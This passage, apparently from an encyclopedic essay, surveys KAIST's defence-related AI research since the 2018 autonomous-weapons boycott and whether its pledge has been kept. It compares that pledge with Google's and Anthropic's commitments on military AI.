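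## KAIST's military research and the pledge's influence since 2018

Soon after the boycott, KAIST formed an AI ethics subcommittee under its institute for artificial intelligence. Jun reported in *KAIST launches ethics subcommittee on AI* (June 2018) that it would study questions such as how people can stay in control of intelligent systems. Jun, whose February article had helped to start the dispute, did not mention the subcommittee having any power to review defence contracts or stop a project.

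On 21 June the institute held a public forum called "Taming Artificial Intelligence" and invited Walsh to speak on the ethical arguments for and against autonomous weapons and on the UN talks. The invitation was a friendly gesture, as he had launched a boycott of the university eleven weeks earlier. According to UnBias, a British research project on fairness in algorithms, the other speakers came from Tokyo, Nottingham and KAIST itself, and Korean journalists attended to follow up on the boycott. The forum was only partly a response to Walsh, since the KAIST research group that helped organise it had been studying the ethics of AI since December 2016.

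KAIST also adopted an AI ethics code, which its web page shows as an image under the heading "Codes of Ethics for Artificial Intelligence", with no date or text version. The code has attracted little attention. *Bureaucracy weighs in on AI, gives it a to-do list*, a Daum news report from November 2020, mentions only briefly that KAIST had developed its own standard. *The Threat of AI and Our Response* (Hwang and Park, 2020) surveys seven South Korean AI ethics charters but omits KAIST's. Neither source attributes a rule on weapons to the code. Even a strict rule would have fitted awkwardly with KAIST's structure, since KAIST organises much of its defence research through a separate body, the Institute for Security Convergence. That institute's director, Joongmyeon Bae, wrote in his *Greetings* that it did not focus on "conventional development of weapons to meet military demands", but he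 mentioned neither the code nor the pledge.

### What became of the Hanwha centre

KAIST's *History of Institute for Security Convergence*, the defence institute's chronology, dates the agreement with Hanwha Systems to 18 October 2017, four months before the opening ceremony that caused the alarm. KAIST also made agreements with two other arms companies. In November 2017 it agreed to open a centre with Poongsan, which makes ammunition, and on 20 February 2018, the day of the Hanwha ceremony, it signed an agreement for another with LIG Nex1, which makes guided missiles. The boycotters mentioned neither company. They wrongly linked Hanwha Systems to cluster munitions, a charge that would have applied to Poongsan, which Norway's sovereign wealth fund had excluded over such weapons.

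KAIST's chronology, which runs to November 2021, does not list a closure of the Hanwha centre. Hanwha had planned to finish the four projects by the end of 2018, but neither partner appears to have announced that they were finished. The centre may simply have ended with its contract.

The partnership continued. In August 2020 Hanwha Systems signed a three-year agreement with KAIST's graduate school of AI, according to Lee's *Hanwha Systems Signs MOU with KAIST for AI Research Collaboration*. The two would test the company's AI platform together, and the company would favour the school's students for internships and jobs. Hwang's *Hanwha and KAIST Establish Korea's Largest Private-University Space Research Center* reports that Hanwha put 10 billion won into a space research centre at KAIST in May 2021. KAIST had said openly during the boycott that it would go on working with the company, so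 these agreements are not evidence of bad faith.

### The armed forces on campus

KAIST signed an agreement with the army on 7 March 2018, two days after the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote to the foreign minister and copied Shin. It signed one with the navy on 23 May, six weeks after the boycott ended. The chronology doesn't give the terms of either agreement. The army agreement preceded, and may have led to, the opening of KAIST's Army AI Cooperation Center in March 2019 and a deal that September to share a supercomputer with the army's analysis group.

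In May 2023 the army moved its Research Center for Future & Innovation from its headquarters to the KAIST campus. *S.Korean Army opens Future & Innovation Research Center at KAIST* (Lee, 2023) quoted an army official as saying that it was the first South Korean military organisation set up inside a civilian university or research institution. The centre grew from two divisions to five, including one for manned and unmanned systems and one for AI and cyber warfare. The army took the idea from the US Army Futures Command, which had created a base at the University of Texas at Austin. Since the centre belongs to the army, Shin's promise about research that KAIST "conducts" does not obviously cover it. The promise would apply if KAIST professors joined the centre's projects, and the army presumably chose the campus partly so that they could.

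Two months later Hanwha Aerospace opened its "Autonomy Hub" at KAIST to develop technology that lets unmanned military vehicles find their own way across rough country without a prior map. *Hanwha Aerospace, KAIST to jointly develop off-road self-driving techs* (Kim, 2023) lists the tasks as recognising the surroundings, planning routes from terrain data, and coping with jammed radio signals. The work was to run until the first half of 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Aero Partners with KAIST to Develop Autonomous Driving Technology*.

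None of these tasks involves choosing a target, but Hanwha was already gathering driving data with its Arion-SMET, a small unmanned vehicle that can carry supplies, casualties or a remotely controlled machine gun. The work on jamming therefore raises Walsh's worry about the submarine again, because an armed vehicle might keep driving after it loses its radio link. The safe rule is that its gun does not fire without that link. The published plans do not show which rule Hanwha or the army has chosen, and KAIST's navigation software would be much the same either way.

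The newest project is a defence AI centre in Daejeon, KAIST's home city, which KAIST will support. It is one of five that the Defence Ministry plans. Jhoo (2026), in *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems*, reported in October that the centre would work on agentic AI, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Such tasks could range from ordering spare parts to planning an attack. The ministry assigned automated target recognition, the most sensitive of the five subjects, to a site in southern Seoul, and command and control to another site. But it also plans joint research across all five, so KAIST may still work on either subject.

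Jhoo linked the programme to the shrinking number of young men available for conscription. The same shortage prompted KAIST's work on a robot that steers ships. KAIST's *Prof. David Hyunchul Shim's Team Successfully Demonstrates Naval Vessel Steering* describes a demonstration in a navy simulator, in which the humanoid robot PIBOT repeats an officer's spoken order, such as "Rudder left 5 degrees", turns the wheel and reports when the ship is on course. The defence procurement agency has funded the work with 5.7 billion won since 2022. The robot only carries out the officer's orders, so this is a very clear case of human control. In the long run, though, a lack of soldiers makes human control harder to keep, because meaningful control requires enough people to exercise it.

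### Looking for a breach

No public evidence shows that KAIST has broken the pledge. KAIST has no known project to build a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, and most of its military research since 2018 is only distantly related to the decision to fire.

A few projects come closer. In 2019 the government chose KAIST to run a Future Defense Artificial Intelligence Research Center for seven years, and two KAIST professors won a six-year, 3.6-billion-won project on groups of unmanned vehicles, as KAIST announced at the time. One operator cannot easily supervise every machine in a large group. One of the professors, Hyun Myung, later joined the Autonomy Hub. *Research Center*, a page on the KAIST aerospace department's site, lists a centre that the defence ministry has sponsored since 2020 to study "guidance and control" and defence in the upper atmosphere. This is weapons research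 in the ordinary sense, since guidance and control steer a missile to its target, but Shin never promised to avoid such research. A missile interceptor also aims at another missile, usually one that a person has assigned to it.

The closest case dates from July 2025, when Hanwha Systems signed an agreement with KAIST, Seoul National University, the internet company Naver's cloud business and others to develop military AI. Hanwha Systems planned to begin with air defence. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Systems Forms Academia-Industry Partnership for "Sovereign AI" Development*, the company wanted software that would analyse threats in real time and help commanders select which weapon to use. Korea Aerospace Industries (KAI) has a centre for AI in electronic warfare with a similar aim, and Hanwha Systems and KAIST are both partners in it. Chen's *KAI Sets Up Artificial Intelligence-Electronic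 Warfare Research Center* places the centre at KAI's facility on the KAIST campus. Venture Square, a Korean start-up news site, described the centre's goal as detecting, analysing and ranking threats in real time.

Software of this kind formally satisfies the pledge because it advises a person, though against a salvo of rockets an officer may have time only to accept its advice. The next step is to remove the officer from the decision, and Hanwha Systems is at least preparing for something like that. *Hanwha chair calls for stronger defense AI capabilities* (Lee, 2026) reported in September that the company was developing "automated engagement" technology and an air-defence system that links sensors to guns and guided weapons. The article did not mention KAIST, and the published account of the 2025 agreement does not specify what KAIST would contribute. It would be unfair to infer a breach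 from two projects at the same company, but an outsider who wanted to check the pledge should start by asking about them.

Russell and other signatories thought in 2018 that they would have to monitor KAIST, but no public evidence has emerged that they have done so regularly or that KAIST has reported on its compliance. Shin's successor, Lee Kwang-hyung, took office in 2021 and attended the opening of the Autonomy Hub. No public statement has come to light in which he or any later president repeats or withdraws the pledge.

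### Geneva and the researchers' pledge of July 2018

Human Rights Watch raised the boycott on the first day of the April 2018 talks in Geneva, but it is hard to show that the boycott changed any government's position. During the meeting, the number of states that the Campaign counted as supporting a ban rose from 22 to 26, with the addition of Austria, China, Colombia and Djibouti. China wanted to ban only the use of such weapons and not their development, although the KAIST dispute was about research. No evidence connects the four governments' decisions to KAIST, and diplomats normally settle their positions before a meeting starts.

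In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute, the American charity on whose site Conn had published the KAIST letter, released a pledge in which more than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals, including Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, promised to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. They went further than Shin in one respect, because they rejected all weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention and did not include his qualification about meaningful human control.

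The KAIST boycott may have influenced the July 2018 pledge, though the pledge's text does not mention KAIST. Many of the same people were involved in both, including Walsh, and they had just seen a public promise work. It is reasonable to guess that the boycott suggested the pledge's form, since the earlier letters had asked governments to act and the pledge committed the signatories themselves. But a third declaration in 2018 was likely even without the boycott, because the Future of Life Institute had released the 2015 letter at the same annual AI conference and campaigners had used the conference again in 2017.

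### Other universities and the South Korean government

No other university is known to have adopted a policy on autonomous weapons because of KAIST. Universities had restricted military research long before the pledge. The University of Bremen committed itself to purely civilian research in 1986, and dozens of German universities later adopted similar "civil clauses". The Science Council of Japan reaffirmed its opposition to military research in 2017. These older policies are broader than Shin's promise, and a university looking for a model would probably have started with them.

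South Korean universities have been working more closely with the armed forces. Ajou University is the ministry's partner at the first of the five defence AI centres. Yang reported in the Electronic Times (2026) that Hannam University will build and run shared computing infrastructure for all five, with 26.8 billion won over five years. In August 2026 Myongji University opened a defence AI centre with the company SIA. The centre's stated aim, quoted in Kim Dong-won's report for ZDNet Korea (2026), is to get technology into military use quickly. All of this could be compatible with meaningful human control, but none of the three universities is known to have made a promise like KAIST's, and no foreign researchers have threatened to boycott them. If the events of 2018 had created a general expectation that universities give an assurance before opening such centres, there should be some sign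 of it by now.

The government's ethical guidelines resemble the pledge in places. Its AI principles, issued in August 2026, include human dignity as one of three core values but have no legal force, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (2026). Shin had also appealed to human dignity, but the government had already done so in a 2007 draft charter on robot ethics, eleven years before the boycott. Hwang and Park found that this draft addressed the danger of robots killing people. They judged that the country's charters as a group responded fairly well to lethal AI weapons on paper, but found it ironic that South Korea had been developing an armed robot for its northern border since 2006. They attributed the gap between the charters and practice to military competition and the charters being voluntary. The country's AI Basic Act, in force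 since January 2026, is binding but exempts AI used only for defence or national security.

Hwang and Park's article is also a fair indication of how much attention scholars have paid to the pledge. The two South Korean researchers wrote about their own country's response to lethal AI weapons two years after KAIST, its best-known university, had renounced some of them. They discussed the border sentry gun and an international campaign but did not mention KAIST. The boycott has interested people who write about protest, such as Crowder, rather more than those who study arms policy.

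KAIST academics have continued to work on the subject. Jeon Woo-jeong, a KAIST law professor, argued in Nature Electronics in 2024 that principles for military AI are very difficult to put into practice through scientific and technical measures, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Military AI Concerns' Professor Jeon Woo-jeong of KAIST, First Korean Legal Scholar*. His argument applies to Shin's principle as much as to any government's, though he may not have had Shin's in mind.

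### Google and Anthropic

Two companies have since made similar commitments and faced more pressure over them than KAIST has. Neither is known to have taken KAIST as a model.

Almost 4,000 Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's work for the Pentagon, which used AI to analyse drone footage. The New York Times published the letter on 4 April 2018, the day Walsh launched the boycott, so neither protest can have prompted the other. In June Google decided not to renew the contract and published a set of AI principles, in which it promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people. The promise covered weapons under full human control as well as autonomous ones, so Google gave up much more than Shin had. Google removed the promise in February 2025, less than seven years later. Its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that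 companies should help them to protect national security.

Google had put its promise in a standing document, so when it retreated, journalists could compare the old and new versions and report what the company had removed. KAIST has no equivalent document, so a similar retreat would be less visible.

In February 2026, the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The department declared the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other defence contractors, and Anthropic went to court.

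Anthropic's reasons differed from Shin's. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI was not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that such weapons might one day be important for defence, and offered to work with the department on research to make them more reliable. Shin had ruled out research on autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control, however reliable they might be. KAIST's stated position is therefore stricter, but Anthropic kept to its own when a powerful customer demanded otherwise and punished it for refusing. No customer is known to have asked KAIST for a weapon that the pledge forbids. The South Korean military would be the most likely to ask, and KAIST, as a state university, would find it harder than a private company to take its own government to court.
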